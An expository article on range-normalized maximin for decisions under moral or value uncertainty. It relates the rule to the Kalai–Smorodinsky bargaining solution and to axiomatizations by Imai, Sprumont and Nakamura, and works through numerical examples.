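# Range normalization before maximin over value hypotheses

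## What does it mean to rescale value hypotheses before taking the worst case?

Range-normalized maximin is a rule for choosing among options when the chooser does not know which of several systems of value is right. She first rescales each system so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Then she picks the option whose lowest score across all the systems is highest. The rescaling comes from welfare economics, where it is used to compare different people's preferences. Philosophers adopted it for moral uncertainty, where someone has to act without being sure which moral theory is right.

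Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* gives a case that shows why rescaling might be necessary. An agent must decide whether to kill one person to save five. She splits her belief evenly between classical utilitarianism, on which she should kill the one, and an absolutist theory, on which she should let the five die. To weigh the theories against each other, she needs to know how the value of a life on the first compares with the wrongness of killing on the second. If someone proposed that killing becomes the right choice once it saves seven people, it is hard to see what could make seven the correct threshold rather than six or twelve.

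### Hypotheses, options and lotteries

A value hypothesis is a utility function that the agent thinks might be the right one. It assigns a number to each option, higher for better options. If the hypothesis is a moral theory, the number represents the option's choice-worthiness, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, define as the net strength of the reasons for choosing it. The option set, or menu, contains only what the agent can choose. Armstrong, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, takes it to be the set of policies open to the agent, each valued by its expected utility (the average over its possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities). The numbers therefore already account for uncertainty about what will happen, and the "worst case" in maximin is the hypothesis on which an option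 does worst, rather than an unlucky outcome.

Maximin is an old rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. It ranks one state of society above another if its worst-off person has more utility than the worst-off person in the other. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) draw an analogy that extends such rules to ethics, with moral theories in place of people and choice-worthiness in place of utility. Applied to value hypotheses, maximin picks the option whose lowest value across hypotheses is highest. A refinement, leximin, breaks ties by the second-lowest value, then the third-lowest, and so on.

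A lottery picks one of several options with fixed probabilities, such as a coin toss between two of them. A theory's ranking of lotteries gives meaning to the sizes of the gaps between its utilities. For example, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use a version of utilitarianism on which saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two others and a 50% chance of saving nobody. On that theory, the step from saving nobody to saving one must be as large as the step from saving one to saving two. In general, a theory yields a utility function with meaningful gaps if its ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It must also be continuous, so that for any option between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it. Finally, it must satisfy independence, so that mixing two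 options with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

Some moral theories only rank options, without giving sizes to the gaps between them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think Kant's ethics is plausibly one of these. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but they don't think it makes even rough sense to ask which gap is larger. Range normalization needs gap sizes, so it can't be applied to a hypothesis that only ranks its options.

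### Why raw maximin has no scale to work with

Each value hypothesis has its own arbitrary unit and zero, even if it satisfies all the axioms. Multiplying all its values by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change how it ranks options and lotteries. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same kind of change. Jeffrey (1971), in *On interpersonal utility theory*, observed that nothing in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory of personal preference depends on comparing utilities between persons. The theory doesn't depend on comparing them between moral theories either.

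Take an agent with two value hypotheses and four options, and for now no lotteries among them:

| Option | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 60 |
| C | 4 | 75 |
| D | 0 | 100 |

The two hypotheses rank the options in opposite orders. On the raw numbers, maximin picks A, whose lowest value is 10. Dividing every value under hypothesis 2 by 100 preserves that hypothesis's ranking and the relative sizes of its gaps, but the lowest values of A, B, C and D become 0.2, 0.6, 0.75 and 0, so maximin picks C.

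A little more relabeling can make any of the four options win. The table gives each option's lowest value under four ways of writing the same two hypotheses.

| Option | As first given | Hypothesis 2 divided by 10 | Hypothesis 2 divided by 100 | 100 added to hypothesis 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **10** | 2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| B | 6 | **6** | 0.6 | 60 |
| C | 4 | 4 | **0.75** | 75 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | **100** |

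In the first column, hypothesis 1 gives every option a lower value than hypothesis 2 does, so maximin repeats hypothesis 1's ranking and hypothesis 2 has no influence. In the last column, hypothesis 2 gives the lower value for every option except D, where the two are equal, so maximin repeats hypothesis 2's ranking. Raw maximin therefore favors whichever hypothesis happens to have smaller numbers. Adding up raw values has the opposite bias. Armstrong worries that theories that assign huge values to large populations would win by default, however little the agent believes them.

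Maximin requires the hypotheses to share both a unit and a zero, because it compares levels across them. This is why adding 100 to hypothesis 1 changed the choice from A to D. A sum requires only a common unit, because adding a constant to one hypothesis raises every option's total equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Two theories can agree about a case without giving us a common unit, because the exchange rate implied by the agreement can differ from case to case. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that a gain in wellbeing counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Both theories hold that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so we could try using the value of saving the second person as the unit. But the exchange rate then depends on how long the lives are. Suppose a drug would give Annie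 and Betty nine more years each, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If both women are 16, saving the second is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If both are 64, it is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so the exchange rate is nearly 17 to one. (The book rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and gets 18.)

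Theories can still share a common scale in some cases. Tarsney describes an agent who is certain that pleasure has value and unsure only whether beauty does too. If her theories agree on everything about pleasure, including how much it matters, a unit of pleasure can serve as the measure for all of them. Rescaling the theories by their ranges would discard that information. The case for range normalization therefore applies only when no such shared measure is available.

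### The rescaling

For each hypothesis, with utility function u, find the value of its worst option on the menu and the value of its best. The normalized score of an option a is then

**normalized score of a = (u(a) − worst) / (best − worst)**

Under hypothesis 1 the worst value is 0 and the best is 10, so B scores 6/10 = 0.6. Under hypothesis 2 the worst is 20 and the best is 100, so B scores (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5. The full set of scores is:

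| Option | Score under hypothesis 1 | Score under hypothesis 2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6875 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B wins whatever units the hypotheses use. Replacing u with k·u + c, where k is positive, doesn't change the score, because c drops out of both differences in the formula and k cancels from the fraction. For instance, if the values under hypothesis 2 are divided by 100, B's score is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), which is still 0.5.

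An option's normalized score is also the probability p at which the hypothesis ranks the option level with a lottery that gives its best option with probability p and its worst otherwise. Hypothesis 1 ranks B level with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of D, and hypothesis 2 ranks B level with an even chance of D or A. So when maximin compares 0.6 with 0.5, it compares probabilities that each come from one hypothesis's own ranking.

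Those probabilities don't measure how much is at stake. A score of 0 means only that an option is the worst on this menu, so Hypothesis 2 gives A a score of 0 whether A is a catastrophe or a mild disappointment. The agent has decided to treat the distance from worst to best as equal on every hypothesis. This decision links the rule to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a compromise from bargaining theory in which every party gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain.

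### From persons to moral theories

Economists call this rescaling the zero-one rule. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces it to Isbell in 1959 and notes that its defenders had always presented it as a way to treat people fairly. His own argument for it does not rely on fairness. Suppose that a person's welfare consists only in how far the world satisfies her preferences. Two people at the very bottom of their rankings then have no preference satisfaction at all, so they are equally badly off. By the same reasoning, two people at the top of their rankings are equally well off. Hausman finds these comparisons so implausible that he treats them as a reason to doubt the preference theory of welfare.

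His argument does little to support the rule used here, because his scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of. He explicitly distinguishes it from a scale that assigns 0 to the worst feasible option and 1 to the best. The worst of a few feasible options can still satisfy a person's preferences rather well.

The main statement of range normalization for moral theories is Ted Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, from his book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Tarsney calls it the first proposal for comparing value between theories. Under the principle, the "maximum degrees of moral rightness of all possible actions in a situation" should count as equal across competing theories. The minimum degrees should count as equal too, "unless all possible actions are equally right according to one of the theories". The phrase "in a situation" means that each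 theory's range depends on the actions available in that situation.

In an example from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, one theory values options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 90 and 100. At face value, the gap between B and C on the second theory is ten times the gap between A and B on the first. Lockhart's principle lets the agent rescale the second theory's values to 0, 9 and 10, which makes the two gaps equal.

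They also note that Lockhart could mean either that the theories really have equal stakes in every situation, or that an agent should proceed as if they did when there is no fact about how the stakes compare. They adopt the second reading, which is easier to defend. Lockhart defended the principle as one of "fair competition among moral theories", like counting every voter's ballot equally however strongly the voter feels. Philosophers still dispute whether equal ranges give theories an equal say.

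### Indifferent hypotheses and unequal credences

A hypothesis that values all the options equally has a range of zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Armstrong excludes such hypotheses because nothing the agent does can affect how well she does by them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord leave the function unchanged and say that its normalization does not matter. That is true when the agent adds up scores, which is the case they have in mind, but under maximin it can erase differences between options. Suppose a third hypothesis gives all four options the value 0.3. Then no option can have a lowest score above 0.3, and B and C tie. If the third hypothesis gives every option −7, all four tie.

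So an agent who uses maximin has to leave out the indifferent hypothesis. Lockhart's wording has the same effect because it makes all the actions maximally right under that hypothesis, and a row of 1s can never lower any action's minimum. Leximin would also restore the choice of B, because when the lowest values tie, it compares the next lowest.

Lockhart's principle supplies only the rescaling. He combined it with expected value, so the agent multiplies each theory's score for an option by her credence in the theory (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1), adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, similarly add up persons' utilities after normalizing them between 0 and 1. Maximin replaces the sum with a minimum, so credences play no role. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord count credences as one of the main differences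 between theories and persons, since an agent can believe one theory far more than another, while persons may all count the same.

In the running example, expected score and plain maximin agree only when the agent's credence in hypothesis 1 is between about 48% and 56%, where both pick B. Above that range, expected score picks A. Below it, expected score picks C, then D as the credence falls further. Plain maximin still picks B when the agent is 99% sure of hypothesis 1, and it switches to A only when her credence in hypothesis 2 falls to zero and she removes that hypothesis from the list.

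## Why does the rescaled rule pick a Kalai–Smorodinsky compromise?

If the agent has to choose one of the four options outright, she picks B, which scores 0.6 under hypothesis 1 and 0.5 under hypothesis 2. A lottery can raise the lower score by giving up some of the higher one. If she picks D with probability 1/11 and B otherwise, she scores 10/11 × 0.6 under hypothesis 1 and 10/11 × 0.5 + 1/11 × 1 under hypothesis 2. Both equal 6/11, or about 0.545.

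A slightly better lottery exists, and it is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to her problem.

### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect to get from a chance to cooperate when they could cooperate in several ways and prefer different ones. Each possible agreement gives a pair of utilities, one per person. Nash also lets them agree on a lottery. In an example from Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a couple who can't settle between the park and the movies can toss a coin, and each of them values the toss at the average of the two outings. The feasible pairs of utilities therefore form a convex set, one that contains every point on the line segment between any two of its points.

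The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the two people get if they reach no agreement. Either person can bring it about by refusing to agree, but any other outcome requires both to consent. Nash's solution is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

His own example has Bill and Jack bartering nine goods without money:

| Good | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
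|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The product of these gains is 60, the largest possible for any trade or lottery over trades.

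### Equal fractions of the greatest possible gain

Nash's solution does not depend on the ideal point, which lists the most each party could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. Bill could gain at most 18, by trading the book and whip for all of Jack's goods, which leaves Jack where he started. Jack could gain at most 8.5, by trading the pen for the book, whip, ball, bat and an even chance of the box. The ideal point is therefore (18, 8.5), and no agreement comes close to giving both men that much.

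The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best feasible outcome at which every party gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, describes it geometrically: draw a line from the disagreement point to the ideal point, and take the highest feasible point on it. If d is the disagreement point, a the ideal point and x the outcome, then x satisfies

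**(x₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂)**

Nash's trade gives Bill 12/18 of his greatest possible gain, or 67%, and gives Jack 5/8.5, or 59%. They can equalize these fractions by making the same trade but letting Jack keep the knife with probability 4/29, about 14%. Each then gets 18/29 of his greatest possible gain, or 62%.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that this is the only two-person solution satisfying four axioms. Roth, in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, credits Raiffa with proposing it in 1953 and mentions a later proposal by Crott based on experimental results. According to Roth, Nash modeled the outcome that rational players would anticipate, while Raiffa described how an impartial arbiter might settle the matter. An agent with several value hypotheses is much closer to Raiffa's arbiter,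 because she makes the decision herself and her hypotheses don't negotiate.

### Why the highest minimum has equal scores

We can apply the solution to value hypotheses by treating each hypothesis as a bargainer and setting the disagreement point to each hypothesis's worst value on the menu. In the running example, that point is (0, 20). The requirement that no bargainer fall below the disagreement point therefore excludes no options, and the ideal point is each hypothesis's best value on the whole menu, (10, 100).

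A hypothesis's normalized score, (u − worst)/(best − worst), is its gain over its worst value as a fraction of its greatest possible gain. So the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the feasible lottery that gives all hypotheses the same normalized score and makes that score as high as possible.

Maximin chooses this lottery because no lottery with unequal scores has the highest possible minimum. If a lottery scores lower under hypothesis 2, the agent can gradually shift probability from it to D, hypothesis 2's best option. The score under hypothesis 2 then rises steadily to 1, and the score under hypothesis 1 can't end up higher because no score exceeds 1. The two scores must therefore be equal at some point along the way, and at that point both are higher than the original lottery's lower score. The same argument works with A in place of D if the lottery scores lower under hypothesis 1.

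The maximin lottery therefore gives both hypotheses the same score. Among lotteries that do this, maximin picks the one with the highest score, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The argument requires lotteries, because without them the agent can't shift gradually from one option to another. It also requires that there be only two hypotheses, so that raising the lower score can only reduce the higher one. If there were three, raising one score might reduce another that is tied for lowest.

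Roth's definition of a bargaining problem requires the disagreement point to be feasible, but no lottery over A–D is worth (0, 20), because the two normalized scores of any such lottery add up to at least 1. Bargaining theorists often avoid this difficulty by assuming free disposal, which means that if an outcome is feasible, so is any outcome that is worse for some parties and better for none. *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016) makes this assumption. With two hypotheses, the assumption is harmless because the extra outcomes don't change which lottery has the highest equal scores.

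### The best lottery over A, B, C and D

The lottery at the start of this section mixed B with D, but mixing B with C is better. Moving from B to D loses 0.6 under hypothesis 1 and gains 0.5 under hypothesis 2, a gain of 0.83 per unit lost. Moving from B to C loses 0.2 under hypothesis 1 and gains 0.1875 under hypothesis 2, a gain of 0.94 per unit lost.

Let q be the probability of B, with C otherwise. The scores are then:

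- Hypothesis 1: 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q
- Hypothesis 2: 0.5q + 0.6875(1 − q) = 0.6875 − 0.1875q

The two rescaled scores are equal when 0.3875q = 0.2875, so q = 23/31, or about 74%. Both are then 17/31, about 0.548. In the original units, the lottery is worth 5.48 under hypothesis 1 and 63.9 under hypothesis 2.

We can check that no lottery does better by giving hypothesis 1 a weight of 15/31 and hypothesis 2 a weight of 16/31. The weighted average scores of A, B, C and D are then 15/31, 17/31, 17/31 and 16/31. Any lottery therefore averages at most 17/31, and the lower of its two scores can't exceed that average. These weights are also the credences at which an agent who maximizes expected score would be indifferent between B and C, which explains the 48% boundary at the end of the previous section.

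The lottery raises the agent's minimum expected score only slightly, from 0.5 for choosing B outright to 0.548. About a quarter of the time she will draw C, which scores only 0.4 under hypothesis 1. If she cares about the minimum score of the option she actually carries out, she should choose B. Nash, by contrast, thought that a fair bargain might consist of using a random method to decide who gains.

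Maximin on normalized scores is the limiting case of a family of two-party bargaining solutions due to Sobel, which Rachmilevitch discusses in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*. Each solution rescales the two parties' scores, x and y, and then maximizes (½xᵃ + ½yᵃ)^(1/a) for a fixed a no greater than 1. At a = 1 this is the ordinary average. As a falls, the lower score counts for more, and as a approaches minus infinity, only the lower score matters.

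| Value of a | Rule | Choice in the running example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relative utilitarianism | B | 0.600 and 0.500 |
| Approaching 0 | Nash | B with probability 5/6, C with 1/6 | 0.567 and 0.531 |
| Approaching −∞ | Kalai–Smorodinsky | B with probability 23/31, C with 8/31 | 0.548 and 0.548 |

The three rules nearly agree here because B and C are both close to an even compromise. They differ in how much they lower the total score to make the scores more equal. Relative utilitarianism maximizes the total, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises the lower score however much the total falls.

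Without rescaling, two natural ideas of an equal compromise conflict. One is that both hypotheses should gain the same amount over their worst outcomes. In the original units, this means choosing A with probability 17/22 and B otherwise. Each hypothesis then gains about 9.1, which is nearly all that hypothesis 1 could gain but very little for hypothesis 2. The other is that both hypotheses should fall short of their best outcomes by the same amount. The agent then chooses D with probability 19/29 and C otherwise. Each hypothesis falls short by about 8.6, so hypothesis 1 loses nearly everything it could have gained.

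After rescaling, equal gains and equal losses give the same compromise. In the compromise above, each hypothesis gains 17/31 of its range and gives up 14/31. *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2011) uses this step to prove that, in two-person bargaining, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is independent of the parties' units and always gives each party at least the smaller of what equal gains and equal losses would give it. No solution has both properties for three or more parties.

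### When zero is the status quo

The equivalence depends on placing the disagreement point at the worst values, but bargaining theorists usually place it somewhere else. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls this point the "status quo". In Kıbrıs's example, a country negotiating to join the European Union keeps its existing tariffs and stays out if the talks fail, which is probably far from the worst possible outcome for either side.

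Bill and Jack's status quo is also well above their worst outcome, which is ending up with nothing. Before trading, Bill's goods are worth 12 to him and Jack's are worth 6 to him. The best outcome for either is getting all nine goods, which are worth 34 to Bill and 16 to Jack. If we normalize each person's utility over that whole range and maximize the lower score, Jack keeps the knife with probability 5/82, or about 6%, rather than 14%.

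The choice of zero can matter more than that. Suppose a default outcome, worth 4 under hypothesis 1 and 20 under hypothesis 2, takes effect if the agent in the running example fails to choose. If we use the default as the disagreement point, the ideal point changes too, because it now depends only on outcomes worth at least 4 under hypothesis 1. That rules out D, so the best attainable value under hypothesis 2 falls from 100 to 75.

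| Disagreement point | Ideal point | Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 20), the worst values | (10, 100) | B with 74%, C with 26% | 5.5 | 63.9 |
| (4, 20), the default | (10, 75) | A with 28%, B with 72% | 7.1 | 48.7 |

In this example, hypothesis 1 does better because its fallback is better. Rachmilevitch's 2010 paper makes this an axiom: a party's payoff should rise whenever its own disagreement value rises, unless the parties can all have their ideal values at once. Range-normalized maximin doesn't depend on the default. Even if the agent adds the default to the menu as a fifth option, no hypothesis's best or worst value changes, and she chooses the same lottery.

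Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the zero point. In bargaining, the fallback matters because a bargainer can reject a bad offer and take the fallback instead. Value hypotheses aren't parties who can reject an offer, so an agent who sets the zero at the worst available value isn't ignoring any threat. She may have some other reason to treat doing nothing as a baseline, but she would need to state it.

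### Menus without lotteries

If the agent can't use lotteries, her two scores need not be equal. None of A, B, C and D has equal scores, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can't select any of them. With free disposal, it would select the highest outcome with equal scores, (0.5, 0.5), which is an odd choice because it is B with 0.1 of hypothesis 1's score thrown away.

*Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (Nakamura, 2025) compares the two rules in this setting, with people instead of hypotheses and the status quo as zero. Both rules maximize the lowest normalized utility, but they treat ties differently. The maximin rule keeps every outcome with the highest minimum, which here means B and every version of B that wastes up to 0.1 of hypothesis 1's score. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires equal fractions, so it keeps only the most wasteful of these. Nakamura notes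 that it can therefore give up Pareto improvements, which are changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off.

An agent choosing between moral theories seems to have little reason to choose the wasteful outcome (0.5, 0.5), since no hypothesis prefers it to B. Equal fractions are a side effect of maximizing the minimum when lotteries are available, and the agent has no reason to pursue them for their own sake without lotteries.

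### Three or more hypotheses

Nakamura writes that the two rules are equivalent whenever the feasible set is convex. That is right for two parties, but it fails for three. Suppose the agent has three hypotheses, and the options X, Y and Z have these normalized scores:

| Option | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lottery that gives X probability p and Y probability r scores p, r and p + r. These scores are equal only if p and r are both zero, which means choosing Z for certain, the worst option on every hypothesis. Roth uses these three points to show that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can fail badly with three parties. If we assume free disposal, the solution improves to (½, ½, ½), but this is still wasteful because tossing a coin between X and Y gives (½, ½, 1).

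Maximin does better here. When X, Y and Z are the only options, it picks the coin toss, whose lowest score of ½ is higher than that of any other lottery. The scores are unequal, but the agent can't raise the other two by lowering hypothesis 3's score. Only X raises hypothesis 1's score, and a higher chance of X means a lower chance of Y, the only option that raises hypothesis 2's score.

Maximin has a problem only if (½, ½, ½) is also feasible, either through free disposal or because the menu has a fourth option with those scores. Maximin then ties this outcome with the coin toss, because the lowest score of each is ½. Leximin breaks the tie in favor of the coin toss, because their second-lowest scores are also both ½ but the coin toss has a third score of 1 instead of ½.

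Driesen describes a procedure for finding the leximin outcome under free disposal. It starts all the parties' normalized utilities at zero and raises them at the same rate until some can go no higher. It freezes those, keeps raising the rest together, and repeats until every utility is frozen. In the example, all three scores rise to ½, where the scores for hypotheses 1 and 2 freeze. The score for hypothesis 3 then rises alone to 1. Each round freezes at least one party's utility, so the procedure takes at most as many rounds as there are parties.

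Leximin avoids the waste, but it can't keep every attractive property that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has for two parties. Roth proved that, with three or more parties, no solution can satisfy all of the following:

- Pareto optimality: no other feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Symmetry: if the problem treats the parties identically, they all get the same.
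- Restricted monotonicity: if the feasible set grows while the ideal point stays the same, no party gets less.

His proof starts with the lotteries over X, Y and Z. Pareto optimality rules out any chance of Z, so the solution is some mixture of X and Y, and hypothesis 3 scores 1. He then enlarges the feasible set to include every outcome whose three scores lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most 2. The ideal point is still (1, 1, 1). The larger set is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). Hypothesis 3's score falls from 1 to ⅔ even though the feasible set grew, which violates restricted monotonicity.

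Leximin gives these answers, (½, ½, 1) in the smaller problem and (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) in the larger one, so restricted monotonicity is the property it gives up. This doesn't look like a serious loss for the agent. In the smaller problem, hypothesis 3 scored 1 only because lowering its score would not have raised the others. In the larger problem it does raise them, and a rule that aims to help the lowest-scoring hypothesis should make that trade.

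Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) proves that, for any number of parties, leximin over normalized utilities is the only solution that satisfies five conditions. The first three are efficiency, symmetry, and invariance to each party's choice of unit and zero. The fourth is that removing outcomes doesn't change the solution as long as the solution itself and the ideal point both remain. The fifth is a weaker monotonicity condition, which Driesen explains as meaning that no bargainer can gain by destroying his own utility. With two parties, Imai's solution is the same as Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

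His theorem assumes that the parties can use lotteries. Without them, even leximin can leave more than one winner. If C scored 0.5 under hypothesis 1 and 0.6 under hypothesis 2, it would tie with B, which scores 0.6 and 0.5. *ナッシュ交渉問題におけるImai解の公理化* (長久 and 田中, 2000) extends Imai's solution to feasible sets that aren't convex, where it can select several outcomes, so the parties don't know in advance what they will get. An agent facing such a tie could pick either option.

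### Weights, and what each score depends on

Symmetry is the condition that prevents the rule from depending on the agent's credences. Driesen drops it and studies versions of Imai's solution in which the parties' utilities rise at different rates, set by fixed weights. His weights reflect differences between bargainers, but an agent could use her credences as the weights instead.

If she is 99% sure of hypothesis 1, she would look for the best lottery whose score under hypothesis 1 is 99 times its score under hypothesis 2. That lottery gives A with a probability of about 98% and B otherwise. The weights help much less if she can't use lotteries. A scores 0 under hypothesis 2, and dividing 0 by a small weight still gives 0, so A can't beat B however confident she is in hypothesis 1.

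Adding a hypothesis affects the choice more directly. Suppose the agent adds a third hypothesis that values A, B, C and D at 5, 1, 5 and 0, which normalize to 1, 0.2, 1 and 0. The scores under hypotheses 1 and 2 don't change, because each hypothesis is normalized using only its own best and worst options. But B's lowest score falls from 0.5 to 0.2, while C's is still 0.4, so C becomes the choice from the menu without lotteries.

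Bargaining theory doesn't always rescale each party's values separately in this way. When the status quo is set as zero, one party's fallback can limit what counts as another party's best outcome. In the earlier example, the default was worth 4 to hypothesis 1, which reduced hypothesis 2's best value from 100 to 75.

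## Which principles single the rule out?

Kalai, Smorodinsky and Imai proved their theorems about bargaining solutions, which take a set of feasible utilities and select a point in it. In *On relative egalitarianism*, Sprumont (2012) takes up Roemer's criticism that very different situations can produce the same set. Restricted monotonicity seems reasonable if the set grew because there is more to share, but if it grew because people's preferences changed, there is no obvious reason why nobody should end up with less. Sprumont therefore works with the preferences themselves. He proves that leximin on normalized utilities, which he calls relative egalitarianism, is the only way of combining them that satisfies five axioms.

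### Sprumont's axioms

A group of people faces a finite set of options and every lottery over them. Each member ranks the lotteries in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and a rule combines these rankings into one ranking for the group. The rule receives no utilities as input, and the group's ranking need not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The five axioms are:

- **Pareto principle:** if every member ranks a at least as high as b, so does the group. If some member also ranks a strictly higher, so does the group.
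- **Anonymity:** if members swap rankings with each other, the group's ranking stays the same.
- **Separability:** members who are indifferent between two options have no effect on how the group ranks those two.
- **Preference for compromise:** suppose the members disagree about a and b, and none is indifferent. If every member ranks c above the worse of the two and no higher than the better, the group ranks c at least as high as one of them.
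- **Independence of inessential expansions:** adding options doesn't change the group's ranking of the old ones, as long as no member ranks a new option above her old best or below her old worst.

Preference for compromise is stronger than it sounds. If we read the two hypotheses in the running example as two people, B and C are both compromises between A and D, and so is an option that scores 0.01 for each person. Sprumont acknowledges that switching to such an option can help its supporters much less than it hurts its opponents, but he still thinks the group should value the compromise.

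Independence of inessential expansions weakens Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Arrow's condition prevents the group from valuing compromise. Suppose A and B are the only options, and each is one person's best and the other's worst. The group should then rank them equally. If D becomes available and B is a compromise between A and D, a group that values compromise should now prefer B to A. Dhillon and Mertens open their paper with a more general reason to give up Arrow's condition: we can tell that one person's preference between two options is stronger than another's only by looking at how both people rank other options.

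Sprumont defends his weaker condition mainly as convenient, because it lets the group ignore most changes to the menu. He calls it "somewhat ad hoc" and doesn't claim that ethics requires it. Yet this is the axiom that produces the scale from 0 to 1. He shows that the other four axioms don't produce it by describing a different rule that satisfies them. That rule scores an option by the share of all available lotteries that a person ranks no higher than it, and then applies leximin. Its scores therefore depend on how many options there are and where they lie. The table shows what happens in the running example if the agent must choose an option outright and the menu gains an exact copy of D.

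| Scale | Scores of B | Scores of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized, with or without the copy | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.40 and 0.69 | B |
| Share of lotteries, A to D | 0.73 and 0.36 | 0.27 and 0.80 | B |
| Share of lotteries, A to D and a copy of D | 0.89 and 0.18 | 0.52 and 0.60 | C |

Switching from B to C just because D is listed twice would be hard to defend. An axiom that forbids only this kind of change is much easier to accept, and Dhillon and Mertens use one. But Sprumont shows that this axiom can't replace his own when there are two people, because it allows a scale that raises each person's normalized utility to a power that depends on the other person's preferences. He leaves open whether it would be enough for three or more.

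### Why the higher minimum wins

Sprumont first proves that the group's ranking can depend only on normalized scores. Suppose two menus each contain a pair of options, and the two pairs have the same scores. The menus can be combined into one, with each person ranking the best options of both menus equally, and the worst options equally too. Nobody's range changes, so the group must rank each pair as it did before. By the Pareto principle, it must also rank options with identical scores equally, so the two pairs get the same ranking.

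B scores 0.6 and 0.5, and C scores 0.4 and 0.6875. To work out how the group must rank them, we can add a mirror image of C that scores 0.6875 and 0.4. This is an inessential expansion, so adding it can't affect how B and C compare. Anonymity makes C and its mirror image tie. The two people disagree about which of these is better, and each ranks B between the two options, so B must be at least as good as one of them. Since they tie, B is at least as good as C.

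We can show that B is strictly better than C by repeating the argument with a slightly improved version of C that scores 0.45 and 0.7375. B still lies between this option and its mirror image, so B is at least as good as the improved version, which is better than C by the Pareto principle.

The argument doesn't depend on how much the person with the higher score loses. An option scoring 0.41 for both people would also beat C. With more people, the proof uses every rearrangement of the scores instead of a single mirror image. Separability matters only for ties among three or more people, where it extends maximin to leximin. Sprumont scores every option 1 for a person who is indifferent among them all, which has the same effect as Lockhart's wording about indifferent theories.

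### Nakamura's axioms

Nakamura derives maximin without assuming that people can use lotteries. He sets the status quo at zero and divides each person's utility by the most she could get. He also assumes free disposal. His rule selects one or more outcomes from each feasible set, and he uses six axioms:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant multiplies her utility in the chosen outcomes by the same constant.
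- **Anonymity:** if the feasible set treats people identically, then swapping people in a chosen outcome gives another chosen outcome.
- **Intermediate Pareto:** no feasible outcome is better for everyone than a chosen one, and at least one chosen outcome leaves no room for a Pareto improvement.
- **Continuity:** gradual changes in the feasible set don't make the choice jump.
- **Contraction independence for equal maxima:** suppose everyone has the same maximum utility both before and after some outcomes disappear. If any of the chosen outcomes remain, those are the new choice.
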